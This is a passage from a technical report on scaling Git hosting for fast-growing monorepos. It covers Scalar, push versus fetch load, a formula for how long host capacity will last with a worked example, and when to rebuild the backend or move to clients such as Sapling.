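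Tuning Git comes first because it takes little effort and is easy to undo. GitHub's *The Story of Scalar* (2022) describes a tool, included with Git since version 2.38, that turns on partial clones, sparse checkouts and background maintenance with one command. Scalar's history also supports staying with Git for longer. Microsoft's *The largest Git repo on the planet* describes an earlier add-on that made files appear to be present but downloaded them only when someone used them. Scalar began as its successor and later became part of Git.

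Datadog found that extra replicas relieve only fetches, so the team should measure fetches and pushes separately. If pushes are the problem, the better options are to send fewer of them, use a merge queue or remove unneeded refs. GitHub's storage, protocol and client teams worked for several months to deal with push failures in large monorepos, so a customer may also have to rely on its host for a fix.

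When buying a host, a team should check how long its capacity will last. If traffic doubles every d months, the time until it reaches the limit is

d × log₂(limit / current peak).

Suppose a host receives 10 pushes a second in its busiest minute and can handle 120. If pushes grew at OpenAI's average rate, the host would have enough capacity for about 29 months. If they grew as fast as Anthropic's merges, it would have enough for only four months.

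Rebuilding the backend makes sense for a company when Git works well for clients but no host can serve them quickly enough, or when the company can't store its code with an outside host. Agents can write much of the server, but the company also needs people who understand Git's storage deeply enough to notice when a plausible design could lose a commit.

Leaving Git is most reasonable when the problems are on the clients. The engineer at Databricks looks after thousands of Git checkouts and has built safeguards to stop agents from damaging them in ways that make Git extremely slow. Pando would leave those checkouts in place, whereas Scion's clients keep only a limited cache and a working copy. Leaving also makes more sense when a company's users are nearly always online and it has enough control over its tools to replace those that depend on Git. A less drastic step is to first try another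 client, such as Sapling, which Meta (2022) released publicly. Sapling works with Git repositories, so a team can test a different way of working while keeping its server.

Fast growth leaves less time to try these options in order. During a five-month project, traffic that doubles every eight months grows by about half, while traffic that doubles every five weeks grows about twentyfold. A company in Anthropic's position therefore has to start the larger change while its old servers still seem to have plenty of spare capacity.
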